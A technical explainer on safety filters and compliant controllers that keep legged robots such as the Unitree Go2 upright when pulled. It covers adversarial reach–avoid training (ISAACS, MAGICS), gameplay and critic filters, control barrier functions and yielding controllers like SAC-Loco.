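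The symbols max_u min_d mean that the controller first chooses its action to make the value as large as possible, and the adversary then chooses the force that makes it as small as possible. The order matters. Suppose the robot can lean left or right, and ends up with a margin of 0.02 if it leans against the pull and −0.02 if it leans with it. If the robot has to choose first, the adversary pulls towards the side it chose and the value is −0.02, whereas if the robot could see the pull first, it would lean the other way and the value would be 0.02. In the Isaacs equation, the adversary sees the robot's action before choosing the force, which is the cautious assumption for a robot that notices a pull only through its effects.

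If V_0(x) is zero or positive, some strategy brings the robot safely to the target against every permitted disturbance. An exact solution would therefore come very close to the ideal filter, if the game lasts long enough for the robot to reach the target.

### Why 36 variables are too many

The standard way to solve the equation exactly is to divide the range of each state variable into a grid and calculate the value at every grid point. With 50 points per variable, a system with five variables needs about 310 million values, which fit easily in a computer's memory. Six variables need 15.6 billion values, or about 62 gigabytes at four bytes each. A robot dog's 36 variables would need about 10^61 values. Leaving out the robot's horizontal position and heading, which make no difference on flat ground, would still leave 33 variables and about 10^56 values. Hsu and colleagues put the practical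 limit at five variables, and Nguyen and colleagues at five or six.

A six-variable model of the robot would leave out most of what its legs are doing, including which feet are on the ground. The Princeton group instead keeps all 36 variables and approximates the value with neural networks. The networks don't need to store the value at every grid point, but they may be wrong in states rarely visited during training.

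### How ISAACS trains the opponents

ISAACS (Iterative Soft Adversarial Actor-Critic for Safety) trains three networks together: a controller, an adversary and a critic. The controller later becomes the fallback policy, and the critic estimates the value of the game for a given state, action and force.

The two opponents first play many simulated games. After every time step, the program stores the state, both choices, the next state and its margins. The critic then learns from a random sample of these records. For each one, it adjusts its estimate Q(x, u, d) towards

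y = γ min{g′, max{ℓ′, Q′}} + (1 − γ) min{g′, ℓ′}

This is the Isaacs equation with a small change that helps training settle. g′ and ℓ′ are the margins in the next state, and Q′ is the estimated value of that state if the two networks make their current choices there. γ is a number slightly below 1. The second part of the formula acts as if the game had a small chance of ending immediately. With γ = 0.99 and the numbers from the second step of the example, y is 0.99 × 0.02 + 0.01 × (−0.1), or 0.0188, slightly below the true 0.02. The second part can never exceed the first minimum, so any error from this change is on the side of caution.

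The controller shifts towards actions that raise Q, and the adversary towards forces that lower it. Both get a bonus for varied choices, which starts high to encourage wide exploration and shrinks over time. The margins make learning efficient because even an uneventful step shows how close the robot came to falling. Nguyen and colleagues compared this with a scheme that gives the controller +1 in the target set, −1 in the failure set and nothing elsewhere. With that scheme, the controller consistently needed more episodes before it began to learn anything robust.

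Training the controller and adversary together can also make them cycle through the same strategies. The controller may learn to brace against pulls from the left, so the adversary switches to the right, the controller follows, and its defence against the left decays. ISAACS has two remedies. The controller can update less often than the adversary, so that it always trains against an opponent that has adapted to it. The program also keeps a leaderboard. Hsu and colleagues explain on their conference poster that it plays saved versions of the networks against all the opponents, ranks them by win rate and keeps the best few. This removes controllers that beat only the newest adversary.

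In their 2022 work, Hsu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated race car with five state variables, few enough to compute an exact solution for comparison. When they used the learned networks directly, the car was safe in most runs but not all. It was safe in every run when they added a runtime check that calculated every position the car could reach under any permitted disturbance. The check made the filter more cautious, and Nguyen and colleagues note that it intervened several times as often as an exact filter would. Nguyen and colleagues replaced the check with a single simulated game against the learned adversary, which is less cautious but makes safety depend on how good that adversary is.

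For the robot dogs, Nguyen and colleagues added the target set to ISAACS, which originally only avoided failure. The same training settings worked for two robots, the Ghost Robotics Spirit S40 and the Unitree Go2. Apart from the robot model, they changed only the inputs, adding four signals for the Go2's foot contacts. The method therefore doesn't seem to need much tuning for each robot.

### MAGICS and the order of play

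ISAACS does not guarantee that training will converge. In *MAGICS*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) attribute this to each network learning as if the others were fixed, even though every change in one alters what is best for the others.

MAGICS treats training as a game with a fixed order of play. The critic leads, the controller follows, and the adversary moves last. Let ω, θ and ψ stand for the adjustable weights of the critic, controller and adversary. L is the critic's error, and J is the score that the controller tries to raise and the adversary to lower. The two opponents update their weights as follows:

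θ ← θ + α ∇_θ J

ψ ← ψ − τ α ∇_ψ J

∇_θ J and ∇_ψ J are the directions of change in the weights θ and ψ that raise J fastest, and α is the controller's step size. The adversary's step size is τ times as large (this τ is unrelated to the arrival step in the game above). A large τ lets the adversary stay close to its best reply while the controller changes slowly.

A game with one weight on each side shows why the ratio matters. Let J = θ² + 2θψ + ½ψ². For any θ, the adversary's best reply is ψ = −2θ, which makes J equal to −θ². The controller's best choice is therefore θ = 0, to which the adversary replies with ψ = 0. If both learn at the same speed, the θ² term pushes θ away from zero before ψ can adjust enough to counter it, and the two weights spiral outwards. With small steps, they spiral in to zero only if the ratio τ is greater than 2.

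The critic has to allow for both opponents' reactions. Its update follows the total change in its error:

D_ω L = ∇_ω L + (∂θ*/∂ω) ∇_θ L + (∂ψ*/∂ω) ∇_ψ L

The first term is the direct effect of changing the critic. The other two account for how the controller's and adversary's best weights, θ* and ψ*, would shift in response. Calculating these shifts requires second derivatives, which take a lot of computation for large networks. In soft actor-critic, the type of learning algorithm that ISAACS uses, an update of this kind took about 10.5 times as much computation as an ordinary one. An approximation reduced this to 1.8 times.

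### What the convergence theorem covers

Wang and colleagues prove that this procedure converges locally. Suppose the weights (ω*, θ*, ψ*) form a strict local equilibrium, at which no player can gain by a small change once the players after it have responded. Then, for some finite ratio τ* and some region around the equilibrium, training that starts anywhere in the region with any τ above τ* converges to the equilibrium with probability one.

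The theorem assumes that the gradients change smoothly and that the random errors in estimating them average out to zero. The learning steps must shrink, but slowly enough that training doesn't stall, and the critic's steps must eventually become negligible compared with the opponents' steps. The leader therefore learns the slowest, which gives the others time to respond. A related result shows that if τ is large enough, points where all the gradients are zero but which are not equilibria are generally unstable, so small random disturbances move training away from them.

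The theorem guarantees only local convergence, which limits it in two ways. First, training normally starts from random weights, and nobody knows whether these lie in the region where convergence is certain, or how large that region is.

A second limitation is that the equilibrium may be only local. The adversary cannot do better by changing its weights slightly, but a very different one might. For example, it may have settled on pulling the robot sideways in mid-step, although a diagonal jerk would topple the robot more easily, because small changes to the sideways pull would never lead to the jerk. The controller would then have learned to withstand the weaker attack, and the robot would appear safe in a simulation using this adversary. Convergence also doesn't imply that the controller can keep the robot upright, since a game in which the robot always falls can have an equilibrium too.

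Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their learned adversary may not be the worst possible one. When they trained a new adversary specifically against the finished filter, it toppled the robot in nearly all of its simulated games. They advise against relying on the method alone where failure would be unacceptable. The robot is required to withstand every pull up to 50 N, but the evidence that it does comes from the attacks found during training.

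The evidence that MAGICS produces better controllers is encouraging but uneven. On a simulated pendulum, its controller won 74.6% of games against the adversary from ordinary training, while the ordinary controller won 53.0%. With soft actor-critic, the figures were almost equal, at 80.75% and 80.25%. In a harder task with a simulated running robot, MAGICS again scored higher, with 1,557 against 1,021. The MAGICS controller also outlasted one trained with ISAACS in a short rope test on a Go2.

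The pendulum results show that a faster adversary alone does not always make a controller more robust. When Wang and colleagues kept the faster adversary but removed the critic's allowance for the others' reactions, the controller won only 38.2% of games against the ordinary adversary in the first comparison, fewer than the controller from ordinary training did.

### What the group has built since

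The 2024 filter either leaves the task policy alone or replaces it completely. A 2025 design by the group, for assisting human racing drivers, made smaller corrections instead but did not allow for outside disturbances. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, extended it to cover them. They drop the target set and use the version of the Isaacs equation that only avoids failure. At each step, the filter makes the smallest change to the task policy's action that satisfies

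min_d Q(x, u, d) ≥ β(V(x))

The left side is the safety value that remains after action u and the worst permitted force. The function β sets how much of the present value must remain. For example, if β(V) = 0.9V, a robot with a value of 0.10 must keep at least 0.09 through the next step. The robot therefore starts to correct its course well before its margin runs out.

This use of the critic needs a more versatile adversary. The 2024 adversary received only the robot's state as input and was trained to attack the fallback policy, so it might poorly predict what could go wrong under other actions. Oh and colleagues also gave the adversary the chosen action as input, and trained it against controllers saved at different stages of several training runs.

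In simulation, a Go2 using the new filter stayed safe in all 50 trials under forces of up to 50 N, compared with 38% of trials using a filter that switched according to the learned value and 16% with no filter. The comparison gives the new filter an advantage, because the robot was attacked by the same adversary the filter used to predict attacks. Fifty successes in a row are also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%. The result is good evidence that gradual correction works better than last-minute switching against a known adversary, but it does not show how the filter would handle an attack it had not anticipated.

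*Winning a Won Game* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, September 2026) examines the hand-picked target set. A robot may enter a target and then be unable to stay there, as when it lands a jump and topples over. The method first computes which part of the target the robot can remain in despite disturbances, using min{g, ℓ} as the margin so that leaving the target counts as failure. It then trains the robot to reach that part, so designers no longer have to assume that the whole target is safe.

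The test was a jump across a 25 cm gap under simulated forces of up to 30 N. In 1,000 simulated attempts, the Go2 crossed, landed and stayed safe 86.9% of the time. With a filter that only required reaching the far side, the success rate was 63.3%, because the robot often fell after crossing. With a filter that only avoided failure, the rate was 0.7%, because that filter didn't require the robot to jump. A real Go2 also made the jump safely.

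Oh and colleagues prove that their filter keeps the task achievable from almost every state where it is achievable, provided the values are exact. They note that this guarantee may not hold for learned values, and suggest statistical tests that could establish how often a learned filter fails. In their simulations, the robot failed in 13% of attempts under forces within the stated limit. Unless those attempts began in states from which no controller could have succeeded, the filter is not yet as dependable within its force limit as an elevator is within its rated load.

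## How a safety filter decides when to take over during a pull

While the robot walks, Nguyen and colleagues' gameplay filter repeatedly simulates the next three seconds as a game between the trained fallback policy and the adversary. The outcome of each game determines which controller moves the legs next.

### One tug, from start to finish

Each game starts from the onboard software's estimate of the robot's current state. The task policy chooses the first action, the fallback policy chooses all later ones, and the adversary pulls throughout with up to 50 N. The filter lets the task policy continue if the simulated robot reaches the target set, a low and nearly motionless stance on four feet, before anything but a foot touches the ground. If the simulated robot falls or runs out of time before reaching that stance, the fallback policy takes over.

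Suppose the robot is trotting towards its goal and nobody is pulling yet. In the simulated game, it makes its next planned move, then crouches and plants its feet while the adversary pulls. It reaches the stance within a second, so the filter does nothing. Now a person hauls the rope to the left just as two of the feet leave the ground, making the torso roll and drift to the left. The next game starts from this tilted state. After one more move of the trot, the fallback policy cannot stop the simulated robot's knee from hitting the ground, so the filter gives the fallback policy control of the real robot. A learned network controls the robot until it reaches the target set, and a simple position controller then holds the stance.

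The filter keeps running the games while the fallback policy controls the robot, and each game simulates what would happen if the task policy made the next move. As soon as the simulated robot survives that move, the real one resumes walking, even if the person is still pulling. A long tug can therefore make the robot alternate between walking and bracing.

The filter simulates an adversary's force instead of measuring the real pull, so it doesn't have to detect a pull before preparing the robot for it, and may brace the robot at a vulnerable moment even when nobody is touching the rope. The simulated force is limited to 50 N, so the prediction is too optimistic for stronger pulls. If a person pulls steadily with 100 N, the simulation starts from a state that reflects the pull so far, but continues as if the force had dropped to 50 N or less.

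On the Spirit S40, Nguyen and colleagues saw the robot counterbalance tugs and spring into a wide stance. Both responses increase w in the tipping formula, so it takes a stronger pull to tip the robot. The fallback policy learned these movements by training against the adversary, without anyone programming them.

The filter can wait before it intervenes because the task policy makes only the first move in each simulated game. Winning a game shows that the fallback policy can bring the robot to safety after that move, which gives the robot an escape plan to follow if it loses the next game. The robot can therefore keep walking until the last moment at which bracing still works. This reasoning assumes that the simulator matches the real robot and that no permitted pull is worse than the adversary's, but neither assumption is quite true.

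### How fast the filter has to be

In the rope trials, the filter ran on a separate computer, which the robot called over a wireless link about 3.5 times a second. For each call, the computer simulated 300 steps, or 3 seconds of motion, and returned a yes or no that applied to the next 10 time steps. The simulation and the filter's logic ran on a single core of an ordinary Intel processor. The wireless round trip accounted for about 70% of the total delay, and Nguyen and colleagues estimate that a computer already on board the Go2 could run the filter with a similar or shorter delay.

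The filter needs so little computing power because it simulates only one game per decision, using an adversary already trained to find dangerous forces. If it drew the forces at random, it would have to simulate many pulls to have a fair chance of including a dangerous one.

Because the result of each game arrives late, the filter works in blocks of time steps. While the robot carries out one block, the computer runs the game that determines which controller gets the next one. In that game, the task policy acts for a whole block instead of a single step. The game's starting state doesn't include a pull that begins after the game has started, so the result may be out of date when it arrives.

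In *Shield-Loco*, Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such delays. Their filter steers a Go2 around obstacles by changing where it puts its feet, and searches for better footholds while the robot walks. In simulation, increasing the number of search rounds from three to six raised the computing time per decision from about 260 to 640 ms. The resulting plans looked safer, with an average of 6.5 predicted violations instead of 9.1. But the robot touched obstacles in 45.8 time steps instead of 28.6, because it had moved on by the time each plan was ready. Shirwatkar and colleagues believe any filter that computes while the robot moves faces this trade-off. They did not test pulls, which would probably make plans go out of date even sooner.

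### Using a critic instead of a simulation

A faster method skips the simulation and relies on the critic's estimate of the game's value. A critic filter overrides the task policy when

Q(x, u_task) < ε

where Q is the critic's estimate for the task policy's proposed action and ε is a threshold. The calculation takes one pass through a small network. If the critic were accurate, it would reach much the same decisions as the simulated game. In practice, Nguyen and colleagues found it often unreliable, too cautious or both. They also had to choose ε by trying a range of values.

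A critic's estimate combines guesses about the robot's mechanics, the fallback policy's skill and the adversary's behaviour, so when the estimate is wrong, nobody can tell which guess caused the error. In a simulated game, the physics engine calculates the mechanics, and the fallback policy is the one that would control the real robot. Apart from simulator errors, the only remaining uncertainty is whether the adversary has found the worst pull.

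A predicted fall is therefore strong evidence, even if the adversary is a poor one, because it provides a specific sequence of permitted forces that topples the simulated robot if the task policy makes the next move. Nguyen and colleagues write that the filter is not "falsely crying wolf" in such cases. If the robot instead loses because time ran out, the game shows only that it did not reach the stance within three seconds.

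A predicted win is much weaker evidence, because it shows only that the robot survived one sequence of forces. If the adversary missed a worse one, the filter approves a dangerous move. This can happen, because a newly trained adversary found such attacks against the finished filter. So an operator has more reason to trust the filter when it intervenes than when it does not.

On the real S40, the critic filter's main fault during tugs was that it intervened too little. In successful runs, it overrode the task policy in 10% of time steps, compared with 17% for the gameplay filter. The robot fell more often with the critic filter, and its successful runs were no faster, averaging 26.8 seconds compared with 26.3 with the gameplay filter. Nguyen and colleagues warn that they could not repeat the trials under identical conditions, so small differences mean little.

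The gameplay filter's caution slowed the robot more on irregular ground, which its training had not included. The robot took 41.2 seconds on average to reach the goal, compared with 33.5 seconds for successful runs with the critic filter and 16.4 seconds for successful runs without a filter. But it never fell with the gameplay filter, while it fell in half of the runs with the critic filter and half of those without a filter.

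### Why the robot has to reach a safe stance

A filter could use a simpler test and approve any move that doesn't lead to a fall within the simulated period. In simulation, Nguyen and colleagues compared this avoid-only test with their reach–avoid test, using games of different lengths.

With the reach–avoid test, the robot never fell, even when the game lasted only 10 steps, or a tenth of a second. But the filter intervened more often in shorter games, because the robot had less time to reach the stance. A trotting robot can seldom come to rest in a tenth of a second, so in the 10-step games the filter rarely let it walk.

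With the avoid-only test, shorter games led to more falls. A rough calculation shows why. If the lowest corner of the torso is 25 cm above the ground, it takes about 0.17 seconds to drop freely to the 10 cm failure threshold. A 10-step game can end before then, so the filter may approve a move when the robot has already started to fall. By the time the filter predicts the fall, the fallback policy has less than a tenth of a second to prevent it. With short games, the robot fell even more often than it did without a filter, perhaps because the late takeover interrupted a gait that might have recovered by itself.

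The same distinction matters in training, and it probably explains why the fallback policies trained only to avoid failure flipped the real robot over. Such a policy isn't rewarded for bringing the robot to rest, so it can learn violent movements that happen to keep the torso and knees off the ground in simulation. Rewarding a stable stance favors movements that steady the robot.

The reach–avoid test is unnecessarily cautious when its games are too short, and designers don't know in advance how long is long enough. Nguyen and colleagues accept this because they would rather underestimate the safety limit than overestimate it. A larger target set would help, since the robot could reach it in fewer steps. The set should also include every state in which an operator may switch the robot on. Otherwise the robot could start in a state from which it cannot win the game.

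### Adjusting an action instead of replacing it

The gameplay filter can only accept the task policy's action or replace it. A control barrier function (CBF) allows smaller corrections. It is a function h of the robot's state that is negative in every failure state, and the filter limits how quickly h may fall:

ḣ ≥ −α(h)

ḣ is the rate of change of h, and α is an increasing function that is zero when h is zero. The closer the robot gets to the boundary of the safe region, the more slowly it may approach it. Among the actions that satisfy this condition, the filter picks the one closest to what the task policy wanted. A robust CBF requires the condition to hold under the worst permitted disturbance.

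As a simplified example, let h be the distance in metres from the robot's centre of mass to the edge of its support area on the puller's side, and let α(h) = 2h. The task policy commands a sideways speed u towards that edge, and a pull can add up to 0.05 m/s. In the worst case, h shrinks at a rate of u + 0.05, so the condition becomes

u ≤ 2h − 0.05

When the centre of mass is 0.15 m from the edge, the filter allows speeds of up to 0.25 m/s, so a command of 0.20 m/s passes unchanged. At 0.05 m from the edge, the filter reduces the same command to 0.05 m/s. Within 0.025 m of the edge, the filter makes the robot move away from it.

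A real robot can't change its speed instantly, and its support area changes with every step, so finding a suitable h is difficult. Designers often build h by hand, and it may protect only part of the region where the robot could stay safe. According to Oh and colleagues, most robust versions also need explicit equations for the robot's motion and the effects of disturbances.

Their own filter avoids this by using the value of the safety game, V, as h. They prove that this works as long as V is exact. From any state where V is zero or positive, the best fallback action keeps the worst-case value Q at V. The filter requires Q to be at least β(V), which is never more than V, so it always permits the fallback action and can look for another permitted action closer to the task policy's.

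In Oh and colleagues' simulations, this filter also made smaller corrections than the switching filter and let the Go2 keep walking forward, while the switching filter often kept it from making much progress. But the switching filter they tested was a kind of critic filter. They did not test the gameplay filter, so their results do not show whether gradual correction is better than a switch based on simulated games.

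*Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) uses a stronger intervention. When the task policy endangers the robot, the filter selects the action that raises the safety value fastest under the worst disturbance, even if that action is far from the planned one.

A barrier can also help during training. *Model-Informed Safe Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion via Step-to-Step Prediction* (2026) used one to keep a minimum sideways distance between the feet of a two-legged walker under periodic outside disturbances. Adding the filter to an ordinary controller cut the violation score from 1.0 to 0.23. Using the barrier to guide training, with no filter afterwards, cut it to 0.13. With both, there were no violations, so a filter seems to work best on a controller already trained to stay within the limit.

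### Keeping the task possible

A robot that never leaves its stance is safe but can't do anything useful. The strict reach–avoid–stay filter for gap jumping, which Oh and colleagues presented in September 2026, requires the robot to remain able to complete its task as well as stay safe. "Strict" means that once the robot enters the target set, it must stay there.

Until the robot reaches the far side of the gap, the filter permits only actions that still allow the robot to land and stay upright. After that, it permits only actions that keep the robot safely on the far side. The task policy only commands the robot to walk towards the far side, so the filter's corrections produce the crouch, take-off and landing.

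The simulations tested each filter on 1,000 attempted jumps with forces of up to 30 N. The full results report whether the robot stayed safe separately from whether it got across.

| What the filter requires | Avoided failure | Reached the far side | Crossed and stayed safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid failure | 85.6% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| Reach the far side without failing | 63.4% | 87.4% | 63.3% |
| Reach the far side and stay safe there | 86.9% | 89.7% | 86.9% |

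The strict filter was not significantly safer than the avoid-only filter. Its advantage was that the robot also completed the jump.

In both the gap test and the horizon study, the unsafe filter was the one that did not account for what would happen after its test ended. In the horizon study, this was the avoid-only filter, which checked only a fixed number of steps ahead. The avoid-only filter in the gap test used a learned value that estimates safety without a time limit. The target sets also differed. A robot that has reached a low, motionless stance can usually stay there, but one that has just crossed a gap is still moving fast and may topple.

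None of these filters can prevent a fall once every available action leads to one. *FAITH* (2026) addresses this case with a filter that estimates the greatest harm an action could lead to, by a measure the designer chooses. The filter makes the smallest correction that keeps the robot safe and, when safety is no longer possible, prioritizes reducing the harm. If the measure were impact force, for example, a robot that could not recover from a tug would try to land softly instead of continuing to brace.

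### Limiting the whole pull instead of its peak

The Princeton filters limit the force at each moment. So, Yu and Fan (2026), in *LEAP-CBF*, instead limit the total effort of the disturbance over time. One of their measures of effort is

A = ∫ |d| dt

where d is the disturbance. If d is a force that always acts in the same direction, A is its impulse. A budget of 30 N·s would cover both a half-second pull of 50 N and a 500 N blow with the same impulse of 25 N·s. A limit of 50 N at each moment would exclude the blow but include a 50 N pull that never ends.

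So and colleagues train an adversary to find the least effort that would make the robot fail under its fallback policy. In the simplest version of their filter, the task policy stays in control as long as this effort exceeds the budget. For a pull, an operator would learn from the result how much more impulse the robot could take, which a walking network's joint targets do not show.

A budget is less suitable for a long tug, though. A 50 N pull lasting ten seconds delivers 500 N·s, which would exceed most reasonable budgets, yet a braced robot dog may withstand that force indefinitely. It therefore makes more sense to limit total effort for shoves and short jerks, and the force at each moment for sustained pulls.

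On hardware, a Go2 had to avoid a small drone that turned unexpectedly. The drone's turns were the disturbance, and none of the experiments involved pulling on a robot. The filter modeled the Go2 as a unicycle, with a position and a heading but no legs, so it could prevent a collision but not a fall.

### Filters that mainly prevent collisions

*One Filter to Deploy Them All* (Lin, Peng and Bansal, 2024) uses a similar model for a Unitree Go1. The model has only three variables, two for the robot's position and one for its heading, so a computer can calculate the safety values directly on a grid of 100 × 100 × 60 points instead of learning them through simulated games. Lin and colleagues did this for 1,000 random arrangements of obstacles, then trained a network to predict the values from a laser scan of the surroundings.

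A pull enters this model as drift. The software compares the robot's actual position with the position it should have reached over the past two seconds:

drift = (actual position − predicted position) / 2 s

If the robot is commanded to walk at 1 m/s for two seconds but a rope holds it back so that it covers only 1.4 m, the drift is 0.3 m/s backwards. The filter uses recent drift estimates to set an upper bound on future drift, and keeps the robot further from obstacles when that bound is high. This works better for a steady drag or a slippery floor than for a brief tug, which may be over before the bound has risen. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this delay.

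The robot attempted a real course with an oil-soaked tarp, using five combinations of planner and walking controller. With the filter, it got through in seven to nine of ten attempts, depending on the combination, compared with at most one in ten without it. In a separate demonstration, someone kicked the robot on a slippery floor, and the filter turned it away from a nearby obstacle.

The filter can change only the robot's forward speed and turning rate. It assumes that the walking controller will follow these commands reasonably well, and treats any error as drift. Because its model has no variable for tilt, the filter also relies on that controller to keep the robot upright, and it registers no failure if a tug topples the robot in an open space.

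*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes a test closer to a tug, in which people kicked and dragged a walking robot. When someone pulled its torso backwards towards an overhanging obstacle, the planner switched to a crawling gait so the robot would fit underneath. The robot also recovered after someone dragged it into an unsafe area. An earlier version of the planner could keep the robot away from hazards but could not lead it out once it was among them. The newer planner steers the robot and chooses its gait, so it still depends on each gait's controller to keep the robot from falling.

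Shirwatkar and colleagues' foothold filter simulates the robot's whole body. When it predicts a collision, it tries 512 variations of the next five footsteps in each round of its search and favours those that avoid obstacles and stay close to the original plan. In simulation, the robot touched obstacles less often with this filter than with two filters based on a unicycle model, and its footsteps changed less.

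This filter requires a walking network that accepts foothold targets, whereas many take only speed and turning commands. It also assumes that the software already has the position and shape of every obstacle. The physics engine could represent a tug, but the simulated futures include no outside force, so the filter does not account for one.

The gameplay filter needs less from the walking controller. It needs a copy of the controller to run in the simulator, but the controller doesn't have to follow new commands, because the fallback policy moves the joints directly. The filter can therefore still try to save the robot when the walking controller can no longer recover from a pull.

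## The case for giving way to the pull

The controllers and filters described so far mostly treat a pull as a disturbance that the robot must overcome. But a person who tugs on a robot's leash often wants it to stop, turn or come along, and has to pull harder if the robot braces itself. Tension also rises if a strap catches on a door handle and the robot keeps walking. In both cases, moving with the pull can reduce the load on the robot's joints, on the leash or strap, and on anyone holding it.

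The case for yielding rests on people easing off when the robot follows. Suppose a person walks away at 0.5 m/s holding the rope. If the robot braces itself, like the crouched robot dog in the earlier example, the pull can rise to about 88 N before its feet slide. If the robot walks along instead, the person feels only the force needed to make it follow. But if the person keeps pulling with the same force however fast the robot follows, yielding helps little, because once the robot moves at a steady speed, its feet must still push against the ground with the full force of the pull.

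### How far to move for a given force

Compliance is how far a robot moves with an outside force instead of opposing it. The simplest rule turns the force into extra speed:

added velocity = force ÷ damping

With a damping of 60 N·s/m, a 30 N pull makes the robot drift at 0.5 m/s in the direction of the pull. Halving the damping to 30 N·s/m doubles the drift to 1 m/s for the same pull. A person leading the robot at 0.5 m/s must therefore keep pulling with 30 N at the higher damping, but only 15 N at the lower.

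The drift adds to the robot's target speed. If the first robot is walking at 0.6 m/s when its strap catches on a door handle, it stops once the strap pulls back with 36 N. It stays caught, but it doesn't keep pulling until something breaks.

Because this rule contains no position, the robot drifts for as long as the pull lasts and stays where the pull leaves it. A spring term changes that. Xu, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *FACET*, trained a robot dog to move like a mass attached to its target by a spring and a damper:

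m ẍ = K_p (x_des − x) + K_d (ẋ_des − ẋ) + F

x is the robot's position, x_des is its target, F is the outside force, and m, K_p and K_d are the mass, stiffness and damping of the imaginary system. Under a constant pull, with a target that stays put, the robot comes to rest at a distance of F/K_p from the target. With a stiffness of 60 N/m, a 30 N pull moves it half a metre however long the person pulls, and it walks back after they let go. The mass determines how quickly the robot responds. With no spring, a mass of 15 kg and a damping of 60 N·s/m, the robot reaches 63% of its drift speed in a quarter of a second.

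The operator can change these settings while the robot walks. With zero stiffness and low damping, a real Go2 followed a string tied to its body, and a fingertip push could start or stop it. With high stiffness, the same controller could also pull loads of up to 10 kg over a pulley, while an ordinary learned controller failed beyond 5 kg.

Yielding also seems to help the robot stay up. In simulation, Xu and colleagues compared their controller with one trained under the same random pushes but rewarded for keeping to the commanded speed. When a sideways push peaking at 400 N hit the walking robot, the yielding controller let it move sideways and regain its balance. The other controller either resisted stiffly or fell. Since the training pushes were identical, the difference probably comes from the rewards.

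### SAC-Loco

No robot can move fast enough to relieve every pull. With a damping of 10 N·s/m, a 25 N pull requires a speed of 2.5 m/s, and the robot may be unable to move any faster if the force increases. *SAC-Loco* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, September 2025) therefore combines three networks. One makes the robot yield, another restores its balance when yielding is no longer enough, and a safety critic selects which of the two controls the legs.

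The yielding network follows the damping rule in a slightly different form:

v* = v′ + kF

v′ is the commanded velocity, F is the pull, and v* is the velocity that training rewards, up to a speed limit. The compliance k is the inverse of damping. The operator can set it anywhere from 0, at which the robot tries to hold its commanded speed, to 0.1, which corresponds to a damping of 10 N·s/m.

The real robot has no force sensor, so training takes two steps. A teacher network first learns the behaviour in simulation, where it receives the true force along with the robot's height and velocity. A student network then learns to choose the same actions from the robot's last 20 sets of readings, which cover about 0.4 seconds. Under forces of up to 300 N, the complete system stayed up in 99.71% of simulated disturbances with the student networks and 99.78% with the teachers. It stayed up in only 70.21%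 when Zhang and colleagues trained the networks without teachers.

The recovery network uses the capture-point model. It tries to move the centre of the supporting feet by

δ = v √(z/g) + Fz/(mg)

The first term is the capture-point distance, and the second accounts for a continuing pull. For a 15 kg robot with its body 0.30 m above the ground, moving at 1 m/s under a 100 N pull, δ is about 38 cm, roughly half of it due to the force. The network also turns the robot until its head or tail points along the pull, because a robot dog withstands more force lengthwise than from the side.

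Zhang and colleagues trained the recovery network on realistic emergencies. They recorded the 150 time steps before each of the yielding network's simulated falls and started training runs from those states. They then ran the finished recovery network from the same states and noted whether the robot recovered. The critic was trained to predict these outcomes from the robot's own readings, as a number between 0 and 1. When the number drops below 0.9, the recovery network takes over, and when it rises again, the robot goes back to yielding. Like the critic filters described earlier, this one relies on a learned estimate, but it was trained with random forces rather than forces chosen by an adversary.

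Zhang and colleagues compared SAC-Loco with FACET and with HAC-LOCO, in which an upper network adjusts the speed command according to an estimated force. They rebuilt both, trained them under the same disturbances and set all three controllers to their most compliant settings. The main simulated test covered forces from 50 to 600 N, 16 directions and durations from 0.25 to 3 seconds, with 30 runs of each combination. A run counted as a failure if the robot fell or its torso touched the ground.

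| Force | SAC-Loco | FACET | HAC-LOCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–100 N | 100% | 99.96% | 99.74% |
| 100–200 N | 99.84% | 93.65% | 94.15% |
| 200–300 N | 99.30% | 80.84% | 67.31% |
| 300–400 N | 96.62% | 72.23% | 43.62% |
| 400–500 N | 91.59% | 56.35% | 28.63% |
| 500–600 N | 84.11% | 35.93% | 18.22% |

The success rates at the bottom of the table are hard to reconcile with a steady pull. Even on a floor with good grip, a constant 500 N would accelerate a 15 kg robot to about 12 m/s within half a second, far faster than it can run. The simulated forces may have risen and fallen during each disturbance. These rows are better evidence of how the three controllers rank than of how much force a real robot can withstand.

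The recovery network and the critic matter mainly under strong forces. Replacing the critic with a simple rule that switched whenever the torso tilted faster than 1 radian per second made little difference up to 300 N, but lowered the success rate from 90.77% to 68.38% between 300 and 600 N. Training the recovery network without the capture-point model lowered that rate to 30.96%.

A person tried to topple a real Go2 by dragging it with a rope attached to a digital force gauge, and continued until the two older controllers, HAC-LOCO and FACET, had each failed five times. The peak force in those failures averaged 120.4 N for HAC-LOCO and 193.8 N for FACET. SAC-Loco never failed, but Zhang and colleagues don't report how hard or how often they pulled it. A robot that moves with the rope also limits how hard anyone can pull.

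The robot also towed a person on an office chair, about 70 kg in total, at a commanded speed of 0.6 m/s, and it moved more slowly when the operator raised k. With k at zero and the speed command at its maximum, it could pull with about 103 N before its walking became unstable. Controllers without learning can also produce such behaviour. In *Task-Space Motion-Force Nonlinear Model Predictive Control for Precise and Compliant Control* (2026), a model-based controller had a Go2 tow a seated person after changes to only a few settings.

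### Giving way at the joints

SAC-Loco moves the whole robot with the pull, but its network still sends target angles to the joints, so a trapped leg keeps pushing back like a spring. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SATA*, avoid this by letting the network command torque directly and passing its output through a simplified model of a muscle:

τ = τ_limit α (1 − sign(α) q̇/q̇_limit)

α, between −1 and 1, is how hard the network drives the joint, q̇ is the joint's speed, and the two limits are the motor's maximum torque and speed. With α at 0.5 and a maximum torque of 23.5 N·m, the motor delivers 11.75 N·m when the joint is still. It delivers half as much when the joint is already turning the same way at half its maximum speed, and one and a half times as much when somebody forces the joint backwards at that speed. The formula therefore works like a damper. It opposes motion, but it has no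 spring that keeps pushing because the leg is out of place.

When Li and colleagues pushed a standing Go2 sideways or lifted its legs, its body moved with their hands and it stepped only when its balance was at risk. With their controller, the robot stayed up through all five sideways pushes made while it was operating. It stayed up through four of five with an ordinary learned position controller and four of five with Unitree's built-in one, so the difference could be chance. The difference was clearer when they pressed the robot down from above, which it withstood five times with their controller and once with the ordinary learned one.

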